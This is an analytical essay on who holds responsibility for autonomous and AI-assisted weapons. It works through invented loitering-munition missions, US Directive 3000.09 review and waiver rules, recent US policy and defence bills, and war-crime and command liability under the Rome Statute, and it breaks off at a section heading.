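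On a warship, the captain keeps more of the responsibility. Aegis is the combat system on US Navy destroyers and some allied ships. Its crew can write "doctrine statements", which are sets of conditions under which the system will act automatically. An invented example is to engage any object closing on the ship at more than 500 knots, below 1,000 feet and without a friendly identification signal. The captain approves the statements and decides when the crew may activate them. A tactical action officer directs the fight from the ship's combat information centre and can usually release weapons under the captain's standing orders. An air warfare coordinator manages the response to aircraft and missiles, and a missile system supervisor works the launch controls.

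If the invented statement were active, a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder would meet all its conditions. If the people who wrote the statement did not consider this case, they made the mistake before the jet took off. The tactical action officer is best placed to catch it, but has to remember the exact wording of the active statements while watching everything else. US Navy regulations describe a captain's responsibility for the ship as "absolute", and delegating authority to the tactical action officer does not reduce it.

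Ukrainian drone teams are smaller and make decisions closer to the target. CSIS describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission as needing a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, and an engineer who prepares the payload. A commander decides whether to engage. In total, one drone hitting one target takes three to six people.

In such a team, the commander decides to attack a particular vehicle or position, and so fairly clearly owes the duties in Article 57(2)(a). The pilot flies the drone into the target and may be the first to see that something is wrong. But software such as Delta can also stream live video to other people. If a headquarters is watching, the team may take its silence as approval, while the headquarters assumes that the team has the attack under control. A clear order would specify whether the headquarters is supervising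 or only watching.

American targeting staffs may soon divide their work differently. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on a new joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April but has not published. Under the earlier rules a person starts each action, but under the new doctrine AI would start some steps under a person's supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Even so, supervisors can correct a step they didn't start only if they notice it is under way.

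### What does the legal adviser do?

Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". It doesn't require a lawyer at every attack or oblige the commander to follow the advice. In the US Army, lawyers normally work at brigade headquarters and above. A small drone team is more likely to rely on earlier briefings or a radio call than on a lawyer on site.

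The legal adviser helps the commander apply the law and the rules of engagement to the facts. Before an attack on a bridge, for example, the adviser might ask who uses it and at what time of day. The commander then weighs the expected civilian harm against the military gain. The adviser cannot countermand the commander's order. If the commander ignores good advice and the attack proves unlawful, however, the adviser's warning may become important evidence.

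The case against giving lawyers a veto is stronger than the case for it, which is that they have less stake in the success of the mission. Judging how much an army gains by destroying a bridge takes military knowledge, and a commander who needed the lawyer's permission could later say that the lawyer decided. The existing rule avoids that excuse, but only if everyone understands that "no legal objection" is advice and doesn't authorize anyone to fire.

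A lawyer advising on a piloted drone strike can comment on the vehicle on the screen, but with a loitering munition that picks its own target, the lawyer has to advise before launch on every vehicle it might plausibly strike. To do this, the lawyer needs to know something about how the software fails, and few lawyers will know this unless the crew tells them.

### One mission from start to finish

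In this invented example, an American brigade keeps coming under fire from tracked rocket launchers hidden in farmland. The brigade has a loitering munition with a camera and software that recognizes this model of launcher. The munition counts as an autonomous weapon because the crew specifies only a type of vehicle. It has passed senior review for use in open country. The crew can watch through the camera and call off an attack while the radio link holds. If the link fails, the munition keeps searching until its time runs out and then dives into a preset patch of empty ground.

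The division's order gives the brigade commander, a colonel, engagement authority for this munition. At 13:00 the fires officer, who plans the brigade's use of artillery and similar weapons, proposes using the munition.

The colonel first asks why the brigade can't use a piloted drone, with a person choosing each target. The fires officer answers that enemy jamming has brought down the last four piloted drones. The colonel's question is partly a legal one. Quéguiner argues that a state with more precise weapons must use them where practically possible. Many other writers leave the choice to the commander, provided the expected harm is not excessive. An autonomous munition may land very precisely but be worse than a drone operator at telling vehicles apart, so the comparison should cover both precision and target recognition.

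At 13:30 a reconnaissance aircraft photographs an area 4 kilometres long and 3 wide. The pictures show two launchers under trees, nobody in the fields, and three farmhouses along one of the shorter edges. The staff exclude a strip 500 metres wide along that edge, which reduces the search area from 12 to 10.5 square kilometres.

The legal adviser asks what else in the area could look like a launcher. The operator says that in tests the software mistook a combine harvester for a launcher about once in every 50 looks. It is harvest season, but the intelligence officer believes the farmers left after shelling that morning. The adviser considers the attack lawful as long as the area stays clear, and recommends a shorter search. The adviser could also have suggested waiting for dark. Quéguiner treats the timing of an attack as a precaution planners can take, and cites US forces in Iraq in 2003,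 who tried to bomb cities at night when the streets were empty.

The colonel cuts the search from 60 minutes to 40, limits it to one munition and one model of launcher, and authorizes the attack at 13:55. The crew launches at 14:00. The munition reaches the area at 14:10 and may search until 14:50.

At 14:18 jamming cuts the link. At 14:25 five combine harvesters drive in from the north. A drone pilot in a neighbouring battalion sees them and reports civilian traffic to that battalion's headquarters, where nobody knows about the search. At 14:31 the munition finds and destroys a launcher. A reconnaissance flight later confirms the hit and finds no civilian casualties.

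The attack went well partly because of luck. If the camera had scanned each of the five harvesters once before finding the launcher, with an independent 2 percent chance of error each time, the chance of at least one mistake would have been 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. The colonel had approved the attack assuming there were no harvesters in the area.

This table shows who had which part in the mission. Another unit might reasonably assign some of the steps differently.

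| Step | Who decides | Who advises | Who can stop it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the weapon | Colonel | Fires officer, operator | Colonel, division commander | Reasons for not using a piloted drone |
| Verify targets and area | Colonel | Intelligence officer | Colonel, division commander | Source and time of each picture |
| Set target type, area and time | Colonel | Fires officer, operator, legal adviser | Colonel, division commander | Coordinates, excluded strip, start and end times |
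| Weigh civilian harm against military gain | Colonel | Legal adviser, intelligence officer | Colonel, division commander | Expected harm and gain, legal advice |
| Authorize the attack | Colonel | Legal adviser | Colonel, division commander | Name, time, and when the authority lapses |
| Load the limits and launch | Crew leader | Operator | Crew leader, operator, colonel | Software version, limits as loaded, launch time |
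| Watch the search | Crew leader | Operator | Crew or colonel while the link holds, then nobody | Video, time the link failed |
| Pick the vehicle to strike | Nobody; the software matches an image to the type | Nobody | Crew or colonel while the link holds, then nobody | Image and match score, if the munition can send them |
| End the search | Crew leader or colonel, or the timer if the link fails | Operator | Does not apply | Time and reason |
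| Assess and report | Colonel | Intelligence officer, legal adviser | Does not apply | What the munition hit, harm to civilians, any malfunction |

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and on when. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the remark, which was about the paper's subject, AI tools that support military decisions. The remark would be hard to apply to this mission. The colonel decided on a model of launcher and a 40-minute period, but no person made the final decision about which vehicle to attack or when.

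The directive requires the military to collect data on how weapons perform after fielding, but not to log each attack. A log would make it easier to apply the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which depends partly on what commanders and operators meant to attack. If the colonel's limits exist only in a conversation, investigators will struggle to tell whether the munition malfunctioned or worked as someone had carelessly instructed.

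### Which duties have no owner?

Nobody in the invented brigade had the job of noticing that civilians had entered the area after launch. The crew had a duty to use appropriate care but couldn't see anything once the link failed. The colonel had moved on to other decisions, and the intelligence officer was studying the next target. The neighbouring pilot saw the harvesters but was not authorizing, directing or operating this munition, so the directive gave that pilot no duty towards it.

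Article 57(1) of the protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, but doesn't specify who must take it. One could reasonably expect a commander to have someone watch the area. Failing to do so could breach the duty to take feasible precautions, depending on what the brigade could spare at the time.

The duty to keep information current has the same weakness. The photographs were 40 minutes old when the munition arrived and would have been 80 minutes old at the end of the search. In 80 minutes, a harvester driving at 20 kilometres an hour can cover about 27 kilometres, far more than the 4-kilometre length of the search area. If the launch had been delayed by half an hour, the crew might have assumed that the colonel's authorization still held, while the colonel assumed that they would ask again. Stating in the order when the authorization expires would fix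 this with little effort.

A loitering munition also makes a known problem with hurried targeting harder to avoid. Quéguiner discusses "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and leave no time for a full assessment. Attackers then rely on criteria set in advance, but must still allow for practical precautions. Human Rights Watch found that American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 worked fairly well for planned targets and much less well for emerging ones. When a munition searches for a type of target, nearly every target is emerging, because nobody knows at launch which vehicle the munition will find or what will be near that vehicle.

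Two other tasks could easily be overlooked: adding up risks across units and passing on changes to the software. If a second brigade sent its own munition into an overlapping area, each colonel might judge the expected harm acceptable without considering both attacks together. The military department must monitor whether changes in the weapon require new tests, but the directive doesn't specify who in the brigade must tell the colonel that last week's update changed the error rate for harvesters.

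Smaller staffs may make these gaps worse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Most of those 2,000 were probably not checking for farm machinery, but with so few people, each has to notice more, and someone with time to spare is less likely to pick up a task that nobody has been formally assigned.

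If both battalions had used a shared map like Delta, the pilot's report might have reached the munition's crew within seconds, but the crew still couldn't have called it off because the link was down. Where jamming is likely, the most useful protection is the limit the commander sets before launch. A search of 10 minutes would have ended at 14:20, before the harvesters arrived, though it would also have missed the launcher. The colonel has to accept missing the launcher or explain why the longer search was worth the risk.

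### What procedures could a unit adopt?

The Cove has published five draft procedures for Australian units to use until formal doctrine is updated. They cover strikes that an AI model recommends and a commander approves, but several would also apply to weapons that choose their own targets.

1. **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the model's confidence score, which model produced it, and any warning about its data. The commander repeats each item before authorizing the strike.
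2. **A bias flag.** Someone marks a recommendation if its training data is of unknown origin, if a partner country supplied it, or if the model has recently changed. The flag doesn't stop the strike, but it requires fuller records and can trigger a review.
3. **A second pair of eyes.** Above a set level of expected civilian harm, or when a partner supplied the recommendation, a second authority must also look at it. The unit fixes in advance how much delay this may cause.
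4. **A script for the legal officer.** The officer runs through five questions. They cover whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike whatever the partner's rules permit. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
5. **A review after the strike.** The unit records the model, its confidence score, the checks made and any data warning. A higher formation collects these records and uses them to improve doctrine.

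The call and response takes little effort and would make a commander hear the warnings. It could also make the confidence score seem more reliable than it is. In The Cove's scenario, the model gives a confidence of 0.94 for one of seven targets on a list. If all seven had that score, the scores were accurate and the errors were independent, there would still be about a 35 percent chance that at least one target was wrong. Commanders need to know whether anyone has checked the scores against real results, which the read-out doesn't include.

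The questions in the legal script are good, especially the first, which makes the commander look for evidence that doesn't come from the same model. But the legal officer in the scenario has only thirty seconds, or six seconds for each question and its answer, so the unit would have to settle most of the answers beforehand. The draft's name for it, "authorisation script", is unfortunate because the commander, not the adviser who reads it out, authorizes the strike. The text does make clear that the script supplements the legal officer's professional judgment.

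In the rocket-launcher mission, a data flag could have warned the colonel about a recent software update, and a review might have uncovered the neighbouring pilot's report. But none of the five procedures gives anyone a task between launch and impact. The brigade would need to add one by assigning a soldier to follow all reports from the search area and giving that soldier a direct line to the crew. The neighbouring battalions would also need to know whom to call.

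## How is an assignment of responsibility formally changed?

An officer can take over a watch in a few minutes, while approving a weapon for a new kind of mission usually takes far longer. Congress has been working since June on a defence bill that could change some of the underlying rules. The quickest changes happen most often and tend to leave the least detailed records.

### Changes inside a unit

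The table gives American practice in outline. Services differ in the details, and commanders add rules of their own in standing orders.

| Change | Who may order it | Form | Record | Who stays answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch handover | The commander, through the watch schedule | A briefing, then a spoken exchange | Names and time in the log | The departing officer, for that watch and for anything the briefing left out |
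| Weapons control status | The area air defence commander, or an officer with delegated power | A radio or data message | The message and the crew's log | The officer who set it |
| Engagement authority | Whoever holds it, if higher orders allow delegation | A written order, or a spoken one when time is short | The order or a log entry | Both the person who delegated it and the person who received it |
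| Rules of engagement | The Secretary of Defense or, for many measures, the combatant commander | A formal request and reply | Both messages | The approving authority for the rule, the unit's commander for applying it |
| Transfer of a unit | The Secretary of Defense between combatant commands, the combatant commander within one | An order giving the start time and the kind of control | The order | The old commander for earlier decisions, and often for training |

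On a US warship, the arriving officer hears a briefing, checks the situation and says "I relieve you." The departing officer replies "I stand relieved," and responsibility for the watch passes to the arriving officer. An arriving officer who isn't satisfied can decline to take over. This procedure works well when the new crew can see everything the old crew was doing, but an autonomous munition may be out of contact. In the rocket-launcher mission, the link failed at 14:18. If the crew had changed shifts at 14:20, the new crew might have found a blank screen and no sign that a weapon was going to search farmland until 14:50. A handover briefing should therefore list every weapon still searching, with its area, target type and end time.

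A subordinate air defence commander can generally make the weapons control status stricter for their own units but not looser. If the region is at "weapons tight," a battery commander may order "hold" while friendly helicopters pass but may not declare "free." The order goes to people, so someone must also change the weapon's settings to match. If a crew acknowledges "hold" but leaves the computer in automatic mode, the weapon may still operate under the previous status.

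Engagement authority is harder to track because it can pass through several people. Under Army Regulation 600-20, the US Army's command policy, commanders can delegate authority to subordinates but keep overall responsibility for their commands. A colonel who allows a captain to launch search munitions still answers for choosing that captain, setting the limits and supervising. The captain answers for each launch. The colonel decides whether the captain may pass the authority on to a lieutenant, and should state this in the order.

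The colonel can withdraw the authority at any time, but the withdrawal affects only people who hear about it and does not stop a munition that is already searching for a target. The order should therefore specify whether the crew must recall or deactivate weapons in the air, and what to do about any that don't respond.

A commander who wants more freedom under the rules of engagement sends a request up the chain of command, describing the measure and the reason for it. Tightening the rules is easier, though an American commander who restricts a measure that the Secretary of Defense approved must report the restriction. American standing rules generally let commanders use any lawful weapon that their superiors haven't restricted, so rules that don't mention autonomous weapons don't forbid them. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council approves the rules, and since the council decides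 by consensus, any member government can block a change.

Transferring a unit can split responsibility for it. Operational control lets the new commander organize the unit and assign its tasks. Tactical control only lets the new commander direct the unit in a particular mission, while the parent organization usually continues to train it. A brigade that borrows a munition crew for a week could therefore decide where the crew's weapons search without having been told that their software sometimes mistakes harvesters for launchers. The transfer order is a sensible place to require a briefing on such errors.

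### When does a changed weapon need another review?

None of these orders can widen the uses for which the Pentagon approved a weapon. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a modified weapon differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive doesn't define "substantially." These invented examples show where the line might fall:

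| What changes | Probably no new review | Probably a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A fix that stops the display from freezing | Camera recognition in place of radar matching |
| Mission | A second patrol route around the same convoy | Hunting enemy vehicles instead of guarding the convoy |
| Environment | A neighbouring stretch of open sea | A busy port |
| Targets | A repainted version of the same launcher | Supply trucks as well as launchers |
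| Countermeasures | More of a decoy that testers already used | A new decoy that defeats the weapon's main sensor |

Countermeasures are the difficult case because the enemy can change them while the weapon stays the same. It is unclear whether a new decoy alone would require the three officials to review an otherwise unchanged weapon again. An intelligence officer or a crew would probably notice the decoy first, but neither decides whether to reopen the review.

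Small updates can also add up to a substantial change. Suppose a weapon mistakes 2 percent of harvesters for launchers when officials approve it, and each of the next twelve updates raises that rate by a tenth. No single update looks substantial, but the rate ends at 0.02 × 1.1¹², or about 6.3 percent. The department should compare each version with the one that officials approved, as the directive's wording suggests, rather than with the previous one. The directive separately requires engineers to retest changed software to check that its safety features still work, so an update should be tested even if it doesn't go through senior review.

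The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent need, but not the legal review. Until recently, Congress had no general right to prompt notice of such waivers. The fiscal 2026 defence act created section 130g of title 10 of the US Code, which requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days after any waiver (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration, and a description of the weapon or technology. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The act also added legal reviews to the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

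The Institute for Law & AI counts the waiver rule among the act's most important provisions for overseeing AI. The rule is useful but has a large gap, because a military department that decides its weapon is exempt doesn't need a waiver, and the law then doesn't require notice to Congress. The most doubtful cases may be those in which a department has stretched an exemption, and Congress won't learn of them through this law. The law does cover any successor to the directive, so renaming the policy wouldn't end the duty to notify. But if a future version dropped the senior review, no waiver would be needed and the law wouldn't require notice.

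### Can a unit use a defensive weapon to attack?

Suppose an American battery protects an air base with interceptors, small drones that ram hostile drones. In automatic mode, they launch by themselves when the sensors find a match, and a soldier can stop them. They are exempt from senior review because they defend a base under human supervision. Enemy crews keep launching attack drones from pickup trucks in a valley 15 kilometres away. The captain wants to put the interceptors on a ridge above the valley and let them hit the trucks automatically, with a soldier still watching.

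The request should go through these steps:

1. **The captain asks the brigade.** The captain may be able to move the launchers, but can't approve a new use for them.
2. **The brigade checks its authority to attack.** Its rules of engagement may already allow strikes on launch crews, and its commander may hold the engagement authority. That settles whether the brigade may attack the trucks, but not whether it may use this weapon.
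3. **The combatant command refers the request to the military department.** The combatant commander can't expand the weapon's approved uses.
4. **The department looks at the exemption again.** The captain could argue that destroying the trucks protects the base. By that reasoning almost any attack would be defensive, and the exemption is for stopping attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. Keeping a soldier on watch doesn't change this.
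5. **The department seeks approval.** The mission, the environment and the targets have all changed. It needs a legal review, new tests and both stages of senior review, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.

Even a move of 15 kilometres warrants this much procedure, because it could greatly change the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose 95 of every 100 small drones approaching the base are hostile. The software flags 95 percent of hostile drones and 2 percent of the others. It would flag about 90 hostile drones and, on average, 0.1 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 900 would be wrong.

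Suppose engineers train the software to recognize launch trucks just as accurately, and 1 in every 200 trucks in the valley belongs to a launch crew. Out of 200 trucks, the software would flag on average 0.95 launch trucks and 199 × 0.02, or about 4, ordinary ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The soldier on watch would have to stop most of the attacks, and reviewers would learn very little about that job from the safety case for the air base.

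A faster option for the captain is to have engineers disable the automatic mode and an operator select each truck. The weapon then becomes semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It still needs a legal review and tests for its new purpose, because nobody has checked what an interceptor built to ram drones does to a truck or to people next to it.

A waiver would also be quick. If the Deputy Secretary signed one on 1 March and the battery used the interceptors from 3 to 15 March, the Pentagon would have until 31 March to tell Congress, so the committees might not learn of the waiver until 16 days after the operation ended. They could then question the decision and discourage future waivers, but they can't count on having a say beforehand.

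### Changes from the White House and the Pentagon

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, could change the duties of every unit at once, but it leaves the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 in force until the Pentagon replaces it. The White House wants the new version to make the Pentagon's adoption of AI "deliberate" and to keep the systems within existing lines of command and commanders' operational powers. The memorandum also tells national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. That seems right about the memorandum as a whole, but its effect on weapons depends on a text that isn't public. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the relevant instructions may remain secret.

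The memorandum's sentence on accountability "at every level of command" does not cover strikes, so it does not change who is accountable for them. The directive's yearly review might change that. If each review reassigns some duties, investigators will need to know which version of the directive applied on the day of an attack, and units will need to know when a new version takes effect.

The memorandum's rule on suppliers would affect units more directly. The Pentagon must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two White House advisers within 30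 days.

Requiring approval is meant to prevent a manufacturer from replacing a version of a munition without the knowledge of the colonel who set limits for it. It should also leave a record of who agreed to each change. But if the manufacturer finds on a Friday evening that its latest update mistakes buses for launchers, it can't switch the function off without approval, and the memorandum doesn't name an official who can approve a fix. A crew might launch the faulty version on Saturday. Contracts should name someone who is on call to approve emergency fixes, and require the company to warn units directly until a fix is approved.

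The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would move responsibilities between organizations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September and that it would have "service-like authorities." A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command and is supposed to consult Congress on the new powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the team's memo, which Vincent obtained, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation passes.

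Delegating is faster than legislating, but a later secretary could undo a delegation just as quickly. A secretary can delegate only the powers of the office, so the command could end up with some of a service's powers and not others. The delegation would therefore need to list exactly which duties it transfers. Suppose the command puts an armed drone boat and its operators aboard a Navy destroyer. The destroyer's captain is responsible for the ship, but the boat's operators report to the command. Without a clear order, the captain and the operators could each reasonably think that the other had authority to launch.

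Other plans overlap with this one. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported in October that the Army was creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Senate's draft defence bill also proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare, which *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) described months before Hegseth's announcement. The Arms Control Association wrote that the draft would mandate this command and make it responsible for joint training, doctrine and operational use, among other things, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary refers only to "permitting" it. Funding is also uncertain. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up funds depend on a separate budget bill that may not pass.

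Hegseth also wants operators and companies to adapt equipment together in fast cycles, with decisions and money closer to frontline units. This is an acquisition plan and doesn't give anyone permission to fire, but the two are hard to separate if a unit can change the software that selects targets. Ukraine's experience suggests that quick adaptation matters a great deal. But a unit that updates its weapons every week could cross the threshold for a new senior review without noticing, and a review that takes months is too slow for weekly updates. The Pentagon could approve a range of changes in advance, such as new radar signatures from a tested list, and require review for any others.

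### What would the Senate's provisions change?

If the Senate committee's draft put the senior review and its required safeguards into law, the department could no longer remove them by rewriting its own directive. The draft would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not oppose autonomous weapons in general, and the Arms Control Association notes that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

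Two Democratic bills supplied much of the text. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 4 June, the day before the president signed the memorandum, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the other bill four days later. The Republican majority accepted the bills' language into the draft, and the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and what he saw as a lack of transparency from the administration.

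Kelly's amendment would probably do less than O'Shaughnessy and Oyer claim. They write that it would effectively override the memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain," but the memorandum doesn't order anyone to remove people, and the directive that the amendment would codify already permits weapons that select their own targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." Officials would still decide what is appropriate, so the amendment would mainly make the existing process harder to abolish.

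Small Wars Journal (2026) quoted Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, as saying that codifying the directive was necessary but that oversight had to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial." In the same article, Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, argued that as systems become more autonomous, their developers' decisions increasingly determine what happens. If she is right, a law that concentrates on commanders and operators will miss some of the people with the most influence.

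Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan to require Pentagon guidelines for AI that supports human decisions by helping to develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks. The plan would cover tools like Maven whether or not they are considered weapons.

As of 9 December, the bill was close to a final vote but not yet law. On 14 July, a motion to open debate on the Senate's version received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House, but its announcement doesn't mention autonomous weapons.

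The June provisions may not have survived. The Senate draft had a section renaming the Pentagon the Department of War, but The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the compromise keeps the old name. The compromise does include some related measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships.

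### How quickly should authority move?

The case for delegating engagement authority quickly is strong. A ballistic missile may arrive before headquarters can respond, and jamming can cut a unit off completely. People near the target may also know more about it than a general does. If slow approval lets an enemy battery keep shelling a town, people there may be killed or injured.

The danger is that authority moves faster than anyone records it. In this invented example, everyone behaves fairly reasonably:

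- **02:10:** A division gives a brigade commander authority to launch search munitions until 03:00.
- **02:35:** The brigade commander passes this authority to a battery captain by radio. Nobody at brigade writes it down.
- **02:48:** Jamming cuts the captain's radio.
- **02:50:** The division withdraws the authority because a friendly patrol has entered the area.
- **02:55:** The captain launches.

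An investigator who looked only at the division's and brigade's records would conclude that the captain fired without authority, although the captain believed, with good reason, that the authority lasted until 03:00. If a munition then hit the patrol, the case might depend on whether the brigade commander remembered a short radio call.

A one-line log entry giving the time, the two people, the weapon, the area and the expiry would have fixed the record. Writing it takes perhaps 20 seconds, so the need for speed is a poor reason for having no record. But the entry wouldn't have stopped the launch. For that, the brigade commander would have had to set a shorter limit, such as 15 minutes, after which the captain needed renewed permission to launch. The captain would then have held fire at 02:55, but would also have done so if the area had contained only enemy launchers.

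For delegation within a unit, quick decisions with short time limits seem better than requiring approval from far away. Speed is harder to justify for changes to the weapon itself, because a bad update can cause the same mistake in every unit that installs it, rather than affecting one attack as a bad launch decision does.

In the 02:55 launch, the targeting records that the Senate's draft would require might show why the munition chose a particular vehicle, but not necessarily whether the captain still had authority to send it. Weapons could record this too if crews had to enter the authorizing officer's name and the authorization's expiry time before launch. Crews would have to enter these details honestly, and a hurried crew might reuse those from the last mission.

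## Who can be held legally responsible when an attack goes wrong?

Once investigators know who authorized a launch, they still have to decide whether anyone broke the law. They can consider whether anyone committed a war crime, whether a commander failed to stop one, or whether anyone committed a lesser military offence such as dereliction of duty. They can also consider whether the state owes reparation. An attack can kill civilians without creating legal responsibility on any of these grounds.

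The SIPRI report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) notes that governments have argued at length about what people must do before an attack, but much less about how to hold them responsible afterwards. A hypothetical case shows why holding them responsible is hard.

A British brigade has a loitering munition like the one in the rocket-launcher mission. In tests, its software misidentified about 1 truck in 500 as a launcher. The brigade's intelligence officer expects the munition to encounter three civilian trucks during its search, so the chance of a mistaken strike is about 0.6 percent. The target launcher has been shelling a town, and the colonel, after legal advice, judges the risk acceptable. The crew is properly trained, the photographs are ten minutes old, and the limits in the software match the order.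 After launch, jamming cuts the link. The munition finds a truck carrying a folded well-drilling mast, matches it to the launcher and kills the two workers inside.

The Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty, set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Ukraine have joined it. When Ukraine joined, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its nationals. The United States has not joined and normally tries its own troops by court-martial.

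### Did anyone commit a war crime?

Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly or through another person, and people who order it or help with it. The colonel and the crew are therefore possible defendants. An engineer who worked on the software is a much less likely defendant, because the article covers helpers only if they act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

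Under Article 30, prosecutors must also generally prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have either meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read those words as requiring near certainty.

The colonel meant to destroy a launcher and thought a mistake very unlikely, so this was not the crime of intentionally directing an attack at civilians. The statute has a separate crime for launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but the colonel did not know that this attack would. Probably no one committed a war crime in causing the two deaths.

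If British forces flew 500 missions like this one, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be about 95 percent. The minister who bought the munitions could therefore be almost sure that they would kill a civilian by mistake, even though each colonel could be almost sure that it would not happen in any one mission. This probably doesn't make the minister a criminal, any more than buying artillery would, since courts judge particular attacks and the law of war allows some expected civilian harm.

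The difficult cases involve recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Suppose the colonel knew that the software mistook drilling trucks for launchers half the time, knew that a drilling crew was at work in the area, and launched anyway. The colonel's guilt could depend on which court heard the case. The ICC might acquit, because a 50 percent chance is well short of certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a stricter view in 2003, when it tried General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that recklessly attacking civilians counts as attacking them "wilfully".

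Bo and colleagues consider the question unsettled and find that unpredictable weapons make it more urgent. They add that international law has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and that failing to take precautions is not a crime in itself. A planner who carelessly fails to take precautions can therefore breach Article 57 of Additional Protocol I without committing a war crime.

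There is a good case for criminalizing recklessness. Without such an offence, a commander who launches a weapon known to be unreliable can be better off legally for not asking what it will hit. Commanders take risks with civilian lives in many lawful attacks, and prosecutors with hindsight might treat an unlucky decision as a reckless one. But the offence would cover only unreasonable risks that the commander knew about, and a record made before launch would protect a careful commander.

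### Why does command responsibility fit a machine badly?

Under command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This holds even if the commander did not order or want the crime. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their control, and to suppress and report them where necessary. Under Article 86, superiors remain responsible if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they did not do what they feasibly could to stop it.

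Article 28 of the Rome Statute asks prosecutors to prove several things about a military commander:

- The commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation.
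- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Command responsibility makes a superior liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The crew in the drilling-truck case committed none, since they honestly believed they had sent the munition after a launcher. The munition cannot commit a crime because it has no intent or knowledge, and a commander cannot punish it. The colonel's superior is therefore not liable under this doctrine, however badly that superior supervised the brigade.

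Some lawyers would extend command responsibility to autonomous weapons by treating the weapon as a subordinate. The "should have known" standard would then cover negligent commanders, who usually aren't liable under Article 30 of the Rome Statute. But this would make a colonel's carelessness with an autonomous munition a war crime, even though the same carelessness with a howitzer would not be one. A government that wants to punish the careless use of weapons would do better to create an offence that covers every weapon.

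Under Germany's code of international crimes, a commander who negligently fails to supervise their troops can be imprisoned for up to three years, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

The doctrine still applies when people misuse the weapon. If a captain deliberately programmed the munition to target ambulances, and the colonel had heard about it and did nothing, the subordinate would be the captain, who used the munition as a weapon.

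### Can a court-martial punish carelessness?

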